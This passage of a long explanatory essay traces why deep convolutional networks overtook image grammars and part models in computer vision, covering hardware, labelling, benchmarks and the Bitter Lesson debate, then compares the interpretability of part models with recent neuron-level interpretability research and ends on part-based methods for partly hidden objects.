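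The main ideas behind AlexNet were old. Researchers had deep convolutional networks by 1982 and were training them with backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to adjust every layer, by 1989. Yuille and Liu, who favour compositional models, agree in The Gradient that most of the basic ideas dated from the 1980s and 1990s and had to wait for large datasets and powerful computers.

### Graphics chips and the hardware lottery

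In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of a delayed idea is the neural network. An ordinary processor (CPU) can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, but it handles few at once compared with a graphics processor (GPU), and it has to fetch data through a narrow channel to memory.

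Convolution is ideally suited to GPUs. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, at about 3,000 positions in the image. This takes roughly 105 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Hooker reports that Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that could classify cats, and that a year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

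Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games and animation. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming them to do other work. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* describes both CUDA and ImageNet as niche developments before AlexNet combined them. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet in five to six days on two GPUs with three gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one GPU, so they put half the filters on each. Its top-1 error was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a one-GPU network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

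Parsing with a grammar is much less regular. In Han and Zhu's program, each rectangle the program accepts changes which ones it considers next. The steps have to run in order, and that order differs between photographs, so most of a GPU's capacity would be idle.

That is a disadvantage for grammars, but it can't explain why the DPM lost. The DPM's search is a convolutional network. Training on more photographs with faster chips would have helped little, because HOG detectors soon stopped improving with more data.

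Earlier hardware had favoured rule-based AI. Hooker points out that LISP and Prolog, the main AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, handled logical rules well but were awkward for neural networks. Several specialised computers of the 1980s were designed around these languages. She accepts that her hardware lottery argument is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips.

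### Capsule networks as a test case

Capsule networks come close to such a test. They represent parts and wholes, as a grammar does, but learn their features from pixels by end-to-end training. They appeared in 2017, when GPUs and large datasets were widely available, and Geoffrey Hinton, who co-created AlexNet, helped design them. If models with explicit part structure had failed mainly because they lacked learned features, capsule networks should have done well.

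A capsule is a vector, or list of numbers, that stands for one part or object. Its length, between 0 and 1, represents the probability that the part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle. When a wheel turns in the image, its capsule should change direction but keep the same length.

Each part capsule makes a prediction, called a vote, about every possible whole. The network computes the vote by multiplying the part's vector by a learned grid of weights, W:

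vote = W × part capsule

If a wheel and a frame belong to the same bicycle, their votes should agree about where the bicycle is and which way it faces. Routing by agreement uses this to decide which parts belong to which wholes:

1. Each part starts by dividing its influence among the possible wholes, equally in the simplest case.
2. Each whole adds up the votes it receives, weighted by these shares. A "squashing" function then shortens the total to a length below 1 without changing its direction.
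3. The network compares each vote with the resulting whole. Where they point the same way, it increases that part's share for that whole.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a few times.

Suppose a wheel and a frame both vote (1, 0) for "bicycle", but vote (0, 1) and (0, −1) for "pram". The pram votes cancel out, so its capsule has length zero throughout. With the squashing function used by Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, which turns a length L into 1 − e^(−L), the bicycle gains ground in each round:

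| Round | Share of the wheel's influence going to "bicycle" | Length of the bicycle capsule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The final shares form an approximate parse tree, in which the wheel and the frame are mostly parts of the bicycle. The network is supposed to work out these links anew for each image, whereas people write the links of an And-Or graph in advance.

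Early capsule networks did well on simple images. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) reported an error of 2.7% on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, matching the best result at the time. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, seven capsule networks together had an error of 10.6%, about the same as ordinary convolutional networks when they were first tried on it years earlier. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the backgrounds, which were too varied for a network of reasonable size to model. A capsule network does best when it can account for everything in the image.

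Hardware held capsules back. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that capsules' basic operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and other accelerators. The software for these chips relies on a few hand-tuned routines, such as standard convolution. The fastest practical way to run capsules in TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main frameworks, was to build them from those routines, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

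Barham and Isard also tried programs that generate new GPU routines automatically. One of these took about 17 minutes to find a version that beat their hand-tuned code, but a full network needs many such routines. They conclude that the field's tools were getting better at running five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore.

Slow software could explain why few people trained very large capsule networks, but small ones had problems too. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested 121 designs. In one set of experiments, they trained networks on AffNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that have been shifted, rotated and stretched, until the networks got 99.2% of the digits right. Each layer but the last had 16 capsules. If routing worked as intended, a capsule would send its output to different targets for different images. Instead, each capsule in the second and third layers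 effectively used fewer than two of its 16 possible targets, and the "parse tree" was almost the same whatever the image showed. On average, only seven capsules in the third layer and six in the fourth were still active after training.

The researchers trace these dead capsules to vanishing gradients, in which the error signal becomes too weak to train parts of the network. They also found that rotating or stretching a digit changed the lengths of the capsules, although it should have changed only their directions. Other groups had already reported that adding layers to capsule networks didn't improve their accuracy, and that removing the routing didn't reduce it.

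The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find named 60.07% of ImageNet photographs correctly with its first answer, compared with about 90% for the best networks of other kinds. AlexNet is a fairer comparison, because those leading networks were very large and learned from many extra images. AlexNet got 62.5% right on the 2010 ImageNet contest using two gaming GPUs. Seven years later, the capsule network, a part-whole model with learned features and much newer hardware, still had not caught up. Better software would have helped capsule networks, but they still would not have formed parse trees.

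### The cost of labels

The three approaches asked very different things of the people who labelled their training photographs:

| Approach | What people marked | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Image grammars | Outlines of objects and their parts | A goal of 20 to 100 examples per category |
| DPM and person grammar | A box around each object | 31,561 boxes in VOC 2012 |
| AlexNet | One category name per photograph | About 1.2 million names |

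The most detailed labels came from the Lotus Hill Institute, which Song-Chun Zhu co-founded in his hometown in China in 2004 to build large datasets. ImageNet used the simplest labels and far more of them. Its full collection has over 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories, labelled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *‘I have to do it’* (Thao and Ngo, 2025) reports that Fei-Fei Li, who led ImageNet, had attended a workshop at Lotus Hill and later named Zhu as an influence.

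Few people expected ImageNet to matter. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Li as saying that before ImageNet, "people did not believe in data". The project took her more than two years and strained her research budget. It attracted little attention for a couple of years after its release in 2009.

A label that picks one of 1,000 categories contains only about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits for training AlexNet's 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and Sutskever found that the network overfitted badly when trained only on the original photographs, so they used random 224 × 224 pixel squares cut from each 256 × 256 photograph, along with mirror images of these squares. This multiplied the number of training images by 2,048, although the new images were very similar to one another. They also varied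 the colours to imitate changes in lighting, which lowered the top-1 error by more than one percentage point.

These tricks use human knowledge about images, such as the fact that a bicycle is still a bicycle when it moves a little to the left or the light changes. Krizhevsky and Sutskever put such facts into the training data, whereas a grammar researcher would try to write them into the model. This added almost no training time, because a CPU could prepare the next batch of images while the GPUs were training on the current one.

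Convolutional networks had an advantage because they could learn features from labels that only name the object, which are easy to collect. The label "clock" does not include the positions of the hands, so a grammar trained on it would have to infer every part and relation, which makes training harder. Some labels were more detailed. Krizhevsky and Sutskever mention LabelMe, a public collection of hundreds of thousands of photographs in which people had outlined the objects, but outlines of whole objects lack the parts and relations in a full parse graph.

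### What reviewers and benchmarks rewarded

Before 2012, the habits of the field put neural networks at a disadvantage. Krizhevsky and Sutskever recall that the leading computer vision conference, CVPR, rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In 2012 LeCun, who had pioneered convolutional networks in the 1980s, wrote to the conference's chairs to withdraw a paper on labelling the regions of a scene, and complained that the reviewers were hostile to methods like his.

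French researchers interviewed in *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) remember the same attitude. One says that until about 2010 it was impossible to publish a paper on neural networks, and that when LeCun visited the laboratory as a guest professor, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. Institutional support was rare from 1995 to 2007, and the small group around LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio relied on a Canadian research institute.

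Machine learning researchers objected to neural networks on the more technical ground that training one can end in a poor solution, so they preferred convex methods such as the support vector machine. LeCun (2007) attacked this preference in a talk, on a slide titled "Convex Shmonvex". He pointed out that the best systems for recognising speech and handwriting were not convex either, and argued that people used them because they worked better. Training the DPM could also end in a poor solution, but it still became the standard detector.

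Reviewers also had better reasons for doubt. One of Cardon and colleagues' interviewees remembers LeCun presenting a ten-layer network that worked no better than existing methods, and explaining that there wasn't enough data. LeCun turned out to be right, but a reviewer in 2005 couldn't have known that. The interviews also call for some caution because the speakers are anonymous, took part in the revival of neural networks, and were looking back after it had succeeded. One of them gives the best rival's error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest as 27.03%, but the official figure was 26.2%.

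Shared benchmarks helped the outsiders, because a contest with secret test labels gave AlexNet a score that was hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces this practice to a speech recognition dataset funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and describes the ImageNet contest as a showcase for deep learning. Krizhevsky and Sutskever also released their GPU code, so other groups could build on the result straight away. Felzenszwalb's group had released the DPM's code as well, so sharing code did not set them apart from the part-model researchers.

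Benchmarks can also narrow the range of methods that researchers work on. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) presents Koch and Peterson's argument that several older methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly around 2014 partly because benchmarks reward accuracy and little else. Deep networks reliably become more accurate as they get bigger, so a researcher who needs a record score to publish does best to improve a deep network. This probably helps to explain why so few people kept working on grammars after 2014. It doesn't explain why grammars lost, because R-CNN beat the DPM on VOC, the benchmark on which the DPM had become known.

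*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Those who had been successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly to deep learning. Scientists who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less citation impact. The study covers machine learning as a whole, not vision specifically, and these findings are correlations. They do suggest that the new incentives were strong and mostly appeared after deep networks had begun to win.

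### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a more general explanation in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but later holds back progress. In his view, general methods that can use ever more computation, namely search and learning, eventually overtake these systems.

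Sutton's cases come from several fields. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching huge numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, except that the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In 1970s speech recognition, statistical models that needed more computation beat systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that vision researchers had discarded methods based on edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features in favour of deep networks.

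Krizhevsky and Sutskever make nearly the same argument about their own victory, writing that hand-engineering does not scale as well as a powerful general-purpose learning procedure. The history of HOG fits this argument well. Grammars fit it less obviously, because parsing is a form of search, which is one of the methods Sutton recommends. But image grammars lacked a way to use more computation and data to improve their parts and rules, because people had to choose most of them.

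The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that deep learning depends on human ingenuity too. People designed convolution so that a network would recognise an object wherever it appeared in the image, and they design new network structures for new problems. Brooks also objected to the vast datasets and the energy these systems need, and doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper as fast as before.

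Brooks is right that convolution builds in assumptions about images. Krizhevsky and Sutskever call these assumptions, which reduce the number of weights to learn, "strong and mostly correct". But the designers of a grammar assume more. Those who use convolution assume that the same pattern can be useful anywhere in an image, while those who write a grammar of clocks also assume that a clock has a frame, hands and numerals.

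Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, replied differently in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He argued that built-in knowledge matters less when data is plentiful and more when it is scarce, or when a system has to handle situations unlike its training examples. A Go program can generate as many practice games as it needs, while a hospital's data is limited by its number of patients. On this view, grammars lost partly because the contests moved to a problem with plenty of data. In face experiments by Zhu and colleagues, good parts greatly reduced the number of examples needed, which supports Welling's point for at least one category.

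Hooker treats the question as open. In 2020 she suggested that the returns from larger networks were shrinking, citing two Google networks as an example. The second had almost twice as many weights as the first, but its ImageNet accuracy was only about one point higher, at 80%. By 2022 the best networks had passed 90%, so accuracy on this benchmark had more room to rise than her example suggested.

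### Would grammars have won with other hardware or incentives?

The decades before 2012 are the best available evidence on whether hardware, labels and research habits decided the outcome. Researchers worked mostly on CPUs, which can handle the irregular steps of a parser but are slow at training deep networks. Vision reviewers wanted systems whose designers could explain each stage, and grammars met that demand. Zhu had an institute producing detailed labels. These conditions were about as favourable to grammars as they could realistically have been, yet DPMs and other simple models led the VOC contest. The one grammar that clearly improved on the DPM was a hand-designed model of a person.

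More computing power of the right kind would have let grammar researchers search more parses and try more rules, but it would not have given them the learned features they needed to compete. The easiest way to get those features was to train a convolutional network, and adding explicit parts to one raised scores by only a few points.

Grammar models could plausibly have lost more slowly. Without gaming GPUs or ImageNet, part models might have led detection for several more years, and somebody might have found a good way to learn their structure. With different incentives after 2014, more people would have combined grammars with deep networks, and those combinations might be better today. That missed progress is the most plausible loss from the field's research habits, though nobody can measure it.

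Zhu thinks the field took a wrong turn. He had closed Lotus Hill by 2010, convinced that huge datasets and machine learning could not produce true intelligence on their own. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," he wrote to Mumford, his former teacher. He calls his own programme "small data, big task", meaning that a system should learn to pursue many goals from few examples. He describes large language models as "big data, small task" and compares them to parrots, which can repeat many words, in contrast to crows, which can solve problems in the real world.

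In August 2020 Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing, where the city government funds his Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Thao and Ngo report, citing The Guardian, that his research there received several hundred million dollars in five years. US agencies had provided at least 30 million dollars for his earlier work. Zhu argues, in an interview summarised in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, that the emphasis on data, computing power and chips is an American narrative that discourages other countries. In the same interview, he calls for China to reform how it evaluates and rewards research.

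Zhu's funding makes it harder to blame a lack of support for any shortfall in his approach's results since 2020. His institute's best-known product is TongTong, an agent that the institute presents as the first artificial general intelligence. TongTong attempts reasoning and planning with a "cognitive architecture", so it does not directly test whether a grammar can find bicycles in photographs. On that narrower task, the leading systems are still large networks trained on large datasets.

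## Were grammar and part models more interpretable than deep networks?

Grammar and part models had a more understandable overall structure than deep networks because people designed it. It is much less clear that their parts represented what people thought they did, and nobody could reliably predict the models' mistakes on real photographs. Researchers have also found more interpretable pieces inside trained networks than most of them expected. So the field lost some interpretability when it switched to deep networks, but less than the usual contrast between interpretable models and black boxes implies.

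### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and separated several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, for example whether anyone can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations are a separate category because they can be useful without showing how the model works.

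For vision models, this suggests three questions. Can a person read the model's structure, meaning which pieces exist and how they combine? Do the pieces correspond to the things they are named after? Can a person predict the model's output for a new photograph?

The small clock grammar does well on all three. Anyone can add up its penalties and see why two hands score better than three. But Lipton argues that no type of model is interpretable at every size, and that a long enough list of rules is harder to follow than a compact neural network. The DPM's score is only a sum of products minus spring penalties, but working it out by hand for one template and one photograph would require over two million filter responses, from nine filters at some 250,000 positions each.

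The DPM also lost algorithmic transparency. Training a rigid HOG template with an ordinary SVM has a single best solution, which the program can find. When training must also infer where the parts are, the result depends on the starting model. Part models became competitive partly by becoming less transparent in this sense.

### Named nodes and unnamed parts

If one of Zhu and Mumford's grammars labels something a clock hand, there is some reason to trust the label, because the program learned from clock hands that people had marked.

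The DPM's unnamed parts only had to improve detection, so one could cover half a wheel and some of the road behind it. The person grammar was in between, because its designers decided that the top part was the head and shoulders but trained the grammar with boxes around whole people. The program could therefore use that part's filter for anything near the top of the box that improved the score.

Programs that also learned the structure produced unnamed nodes, as in Tu and colleagues' grammars of animal faces and the part dictionaries that Yuille and Mottaghi studied. Researchers have to look at the image patches that match such a node to find out what it stands for, which is also how they study a unit in a neural network.

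### What HOG features hid

The positions and scores of a DPM's parts don't explain why a filter matched. In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) describe a DPM that gave a patch of sea a high score as a car. They built a tool to visualize the patch as the detector represented it.

HOG discards information, so many different images have the same HOG features and no formula can recover the original. Vondrick and colleagues instead learned two matched dictionaries of about 1,000 entries each, using about a million examples. One dictionary, U, holds pieces of images, and the other, V, holds the HOG features of those pieces. To turn a list of features y back into an image, the program looks for a small set of coefficients α that satisfies the first line below, then uses them in the second:

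y ≈ V × α

image = U × α

The rebuilt patch of sea looked like a car. Other confident false alarms for cars, chairs and people also looked like real examples of those objects when rebuilt. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these errors, and that more data or a better learning algorithm probably wouldn't remove them.

One cause is that HOG adjusts for contrast. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, viewers cannot see the background, but the image rebuilt from HOG shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind the man.

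Researchers usually displayed HOG features as diagrams, with small strokes showing the edge directions in each cell. Vondrick and colleagues tested whether people could read these diagrams. They used 2,000 image windows, each containing an object from one of VOC's twenty categories, and asked people to name the category. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| What people saw | Who judged | Correct |
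|---|---|---|
| HOG diagram | Online workers | 19% |
| HOG diagram | PhD students in computer vision | 23% |
| Image rebuilt from HOG | Online workers | 38% |

Each number in a HOG description has a simple meaning, such as the strength of the horizontal edges in one cell. But even people trained in computer vision usually couldn't recognise an object from a diagram of those numbers. Lipton's definition of decomposability accounts for this problem by excluding some models with heavily engineered features.

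The rebuilt images also need caution, because the dictionaries can add plausible detail. One version colours grass and sky correctly from HOG features alone, but gives man-made objects arbitrary colours. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), a longer paper on the method, describes a test in which online workers looked at rebuilt images of the DPM's top detections, about a fifth of them correct, and judged which ones were real objects. They did as well as the DPM on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. If the rebuilt images were mostly invented detail, the workers should have done much worse. They were almost perfect with the original photographs of chairs.

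People could use the rebuilt images to predict roughly how well a detector would perform, since the categories they recognised most easily were mostly those on which detectors had the highest average precision (rank correlation 0.77). This is much weaker than being able to predict a specific error, such as mistaking a particular patch of sea for a car. Even this hand-designed system also needed a post-hoc explanation, which the rebuilt images provided. In the 2015 paper, the same method also produced blurry but recognisable images from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

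### Does a label make a node readable?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more general argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He starts with a small causal diagram that looks completely transparent, like those in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. In the diagram, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

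But the calculations don't use the labels. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and how these affect sleep. If every label were replaced with a random string, the model would work exactly as before, but a reader could no longer tell what it is about. Wentworth sees interpretability as the task of connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world. A node called "tree" needs the same test as a neuron that seems to respond to trees, and the name can mislead people into skipping that test. On this view, it is almost lucky that deep learning is winning, because its nodes have no labels to make people think they understand them.

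This argument is strong for learned nodes, including the DPM's parts. It is weaker for a grammar trained on parts that people outlined, because the outlines determined which pixels the program learned from. The outlines still don't guarantee that the node responds to hands and not to scratches, and networks trained on labelled concepts can also encode other information in those concepts.

In several replies to Wentworth's post, commenters argue that probabilistic models and neural networks differ in their degree of interpretability. One commenter compares the number of unlabelled parameters each approach needs for the same task. If a probabilistic model needs 5 and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense. This commenter would have preferred a title with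 the claim that logic and probability systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

Another reply is that the builders of a part model know the procedure that uses its nodes, even if they can't say what the nodes represent. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on a huge network of variables, that would be a major advance, even if the variables remained unexplained. People who build the probabilistic model directly know this from the start. The same is true of the DPM. Its filters may be obscure, but its builders know that it adds filter responses, subtracts spring penalties and takes the best placement. This seems to be the strongest argument that part models were more interpretable, and it doesn't depend on how the nodes are labelled.

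Mistakes in hand-written models are also often easier to repair. If a clock grammar accepts scratches as hands, its designer can require every hand to reach the centre of the dial. A convolutional network with the same problem has no single rule to change, so its designer would usually have to train it on more scratched clocks.

In the same discussion, the writer Gwern suggested that "any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful". A commenter who works on probabilistic programming replied that people have written large, useful models that they can read, including the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software. The commenter thought that readable models might be less capable of learning low-level visual patterns, but perhaps not of learning how furniture-like objects fit together. The vision results fit the claim about low-level patterns well, since hand-designed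 features were the DPM's weakest component. The claim about how objects fit together is harder to judge, because most attempts to learn part structure depended on those weak features.

### Parts inside convolutional networks

Convolutional networks also learned to detect parts. Girshick and colleagues had already found AlexNet filters for faces, cats' heads and pieces of circles. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced how such detectors combine in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014.

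One of its neurons (a neuron here is the output of one filter) responds to cars. Olah and colleagues read the weights leading into it and found that it draws on earlier neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows near the top of the neuron's field of view raise its response, and so do wheels near the bottom. This is close to a rule in an And-Or graph, but nobody had written it. The researchers called such a group of connected neurons a circuit.

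The next step in the network was harder to interpret. The car signal seemed to spread into several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. Other neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they appeared to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, interpreting neurons one at a time would not work. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate a network's activity into a larger set of cleaner features, and studied those instead of the neurons.

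### The return to single neurons

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks this was largely a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October 2026, argues that the evidence from InceptionV1 had been misread. Nothing later in the network uses the combination of dog neurons to recover the car. Cammarata found that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

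Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer techniques for helping deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new versions, which used the same training data and were no larger. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars. This is the most direct evidence in vision that a competitive kind of network can have parts that people can name.

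The claims about language models are less certain. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that, even by its most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

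These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the researcher includes. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone looking only at the finished neuron might count two unrelated jobs, while Cammarata counts one that grew. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise.

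*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports stricter tests on one newer Qwen model. AI agents experimented on its neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The second result is more impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. The descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest responses, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

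In a language model, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its current activation, to a running total that passes through the layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study of how neurons affect the output, Shone and Dunlap (2026) translated these contributions into words, then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

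One neuron in their study makes the model more likely to produce the word "John", whether the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but it has a single, simple effect. The 1% figure therefore measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, although both support the view that single neurons are worth interpreting. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features.

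Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence unless it also predicts something. Superposition may also survive elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it not in the neurons but in the running total between layers, where there is more need for compression.

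### From readable neurons to predictable decisions

Even if nearly every neuron has a clear job, a person may not be able to predict what the whole model will do. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That sounds as if each decision depends on only a few neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needed per token:

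| Model | Share of neurons needed | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gemma 3 | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Largest Gemma 3 | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

Larger models need more neurons for each word, though these make up a smaller share of the total. Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for every word, even if each one is clear, so these models fail Lipton's test of simulatability by a wide margin.

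Readable neurons can still be useful even when they don't allow full prediction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

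Other researchers think the larger problem is almost untouched. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Hilton's standard for understanding is demanding. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks as a challenge to the field. The largest one that Hilton's group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial efforts to understand one with 432 have failed.

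A DPM template with eight parts has 32 spring parameters, four for each part. These are easy to interpret because the designers gave each one a fixed function, such as penalising sideways movement. The template's filters contain far more parameters, and training determined what they detect.

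## Where does explicit part structure still help?

Explicit parts have helped most with partly hidden objects, when the network they were compared with had been trained only on fully visible ones. Their best-known success with few training examples was on distorted text, but a convolutional network did better little more than a year later. Most of the systems below add parts on top of a deep network's learned features, so they test whether part structure helps a network, not whether a grammar could replace one.

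### When part of an object is hidden

If a bin hides a car's wheel, the wheel filter gives a low score, and an ordinary sum counts that score against the car even though the wheel is still there. To deal with this problem, the 2011 person grammar included rules for people whose lower parts are hidden. Later researchers wanted a method that would work for any part of any object.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, started from "visual concepts", which are clusters of similar activity patterns inside a trained convolutional network. Many of them roughly match parts of objects. To find a named part, such as a car's front window, the program lets 45 visual concepts vote. A vote is high if the concept responds more strongly than it usually does away from windows, and if it does so at a typical distance and direction from the window. A wheel can therefore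 vote for a window some way above it. The program then ignores all negative votes:

score = Σ max(0, vote)

If the edge of the roof scores +2.0, a door pillar +1.5 and a hidden wheel −3.0, an ordinary sum gives 0.5, but this rule gives 3.5. The drawback is that a missing wheel never counts against an image window, even when nothing covers the place where it should be.

Wang and colleagues compared voting with Faster R-CNN, a successor to R-CNN, at finding the parts of six kinds of vehicle. Both had trained only on unobstructed vehicles. The mAP scores were:

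| Share of the vehicle hidden | Faster R-CNN | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| 20–40% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| 40–60% | 26.2% | 28.6% |
| 60–80% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

When objects were partly hidden, voting led Faster R-CNN by two or three points, but both methods lost most of their accuracy. The lead depended heavily on bicycles. At the heaviest level of occlusion, voting scored 54% on bicycle parts against 37% for Faster R-CNN, but only 10% on bus parts against 18%. Without the bicycles, Faster R-CNN would have been slightly ahead at that level.

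*DeepVoting* (2017) built the voting scheme into a network. A convolutional layer with large filters, such as 15 × 15, collects the votes, so distant clues can still help detect a part when the nearer ones are hidden.

Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) modeled occlusion more completely in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. They kept the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the 16-layer network that had improved R-CNN, and replaced its fully connected layers with a compositional model. For each category, this model records which feature patterns to expect at each position, with separate versions that roughly correspond to different viewpoints. It also has five occluder models, learned from pictures that contain none of the objects. These have no spatial layout because an occluder can appear anywhere.

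At each position p, the object model and the best occluder model compete to explain the features, and the higher score counts:

score = Σ max(object score at p, occluder score at p)

Take a bicycle whose rear wheel is behind a bin, and suppose the flat side of the bin looks a little like a bus. With invented scores on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better:

| Position | Bicycle model | Bus model | Occluder model |
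|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | −1 | −4 | −6 |
| Frame | −1 | −4 | −6 |
| Handlebars | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| Rear wheel, behind the bin | −14 | −2 | −6 |

Without an occluder model, the bus wins with a score of −15 against the bicycle's −17. With one, the bicycle's score at the last position rises to −6 and its total to −9, while the bus stays at −15. Unlike the voting scheme, this model penalizes treating a position as hidden, so a category that needed an occluder at all four positions would score −24.

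Backpropagation can train the whole system, which improved its accuracy. The group's previous compositional model, which they had not trained this way, correctly named 92.1% of unobstructed vehicles, compared with 99.3% for the new model and 99.2% for VGG-16. When pasted objects hid 60–80% of each vehicle, the old model scored 87.1%, the new one 88.4% and VGG-16 62.2%. The old model already had most of the robustness to obstruction, so the new design's main gain was on unobstructed images.

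Kortylewski and colleagues also tested real photographs from COCO in which other things blocked the view of a vehicle. They trained each system twice, first on unobstructed vehicles and then with artificial occluders pasted over the training images. These are the percentages named correctly:

| Share hidden | Test images | VGG-16 | Compositional | VGG-16, pasted occluders | Compositional, pasted occluders |
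|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,036 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 20–40% | 768 | 88.7% | 95.3% | 92.3% | 95.8% |
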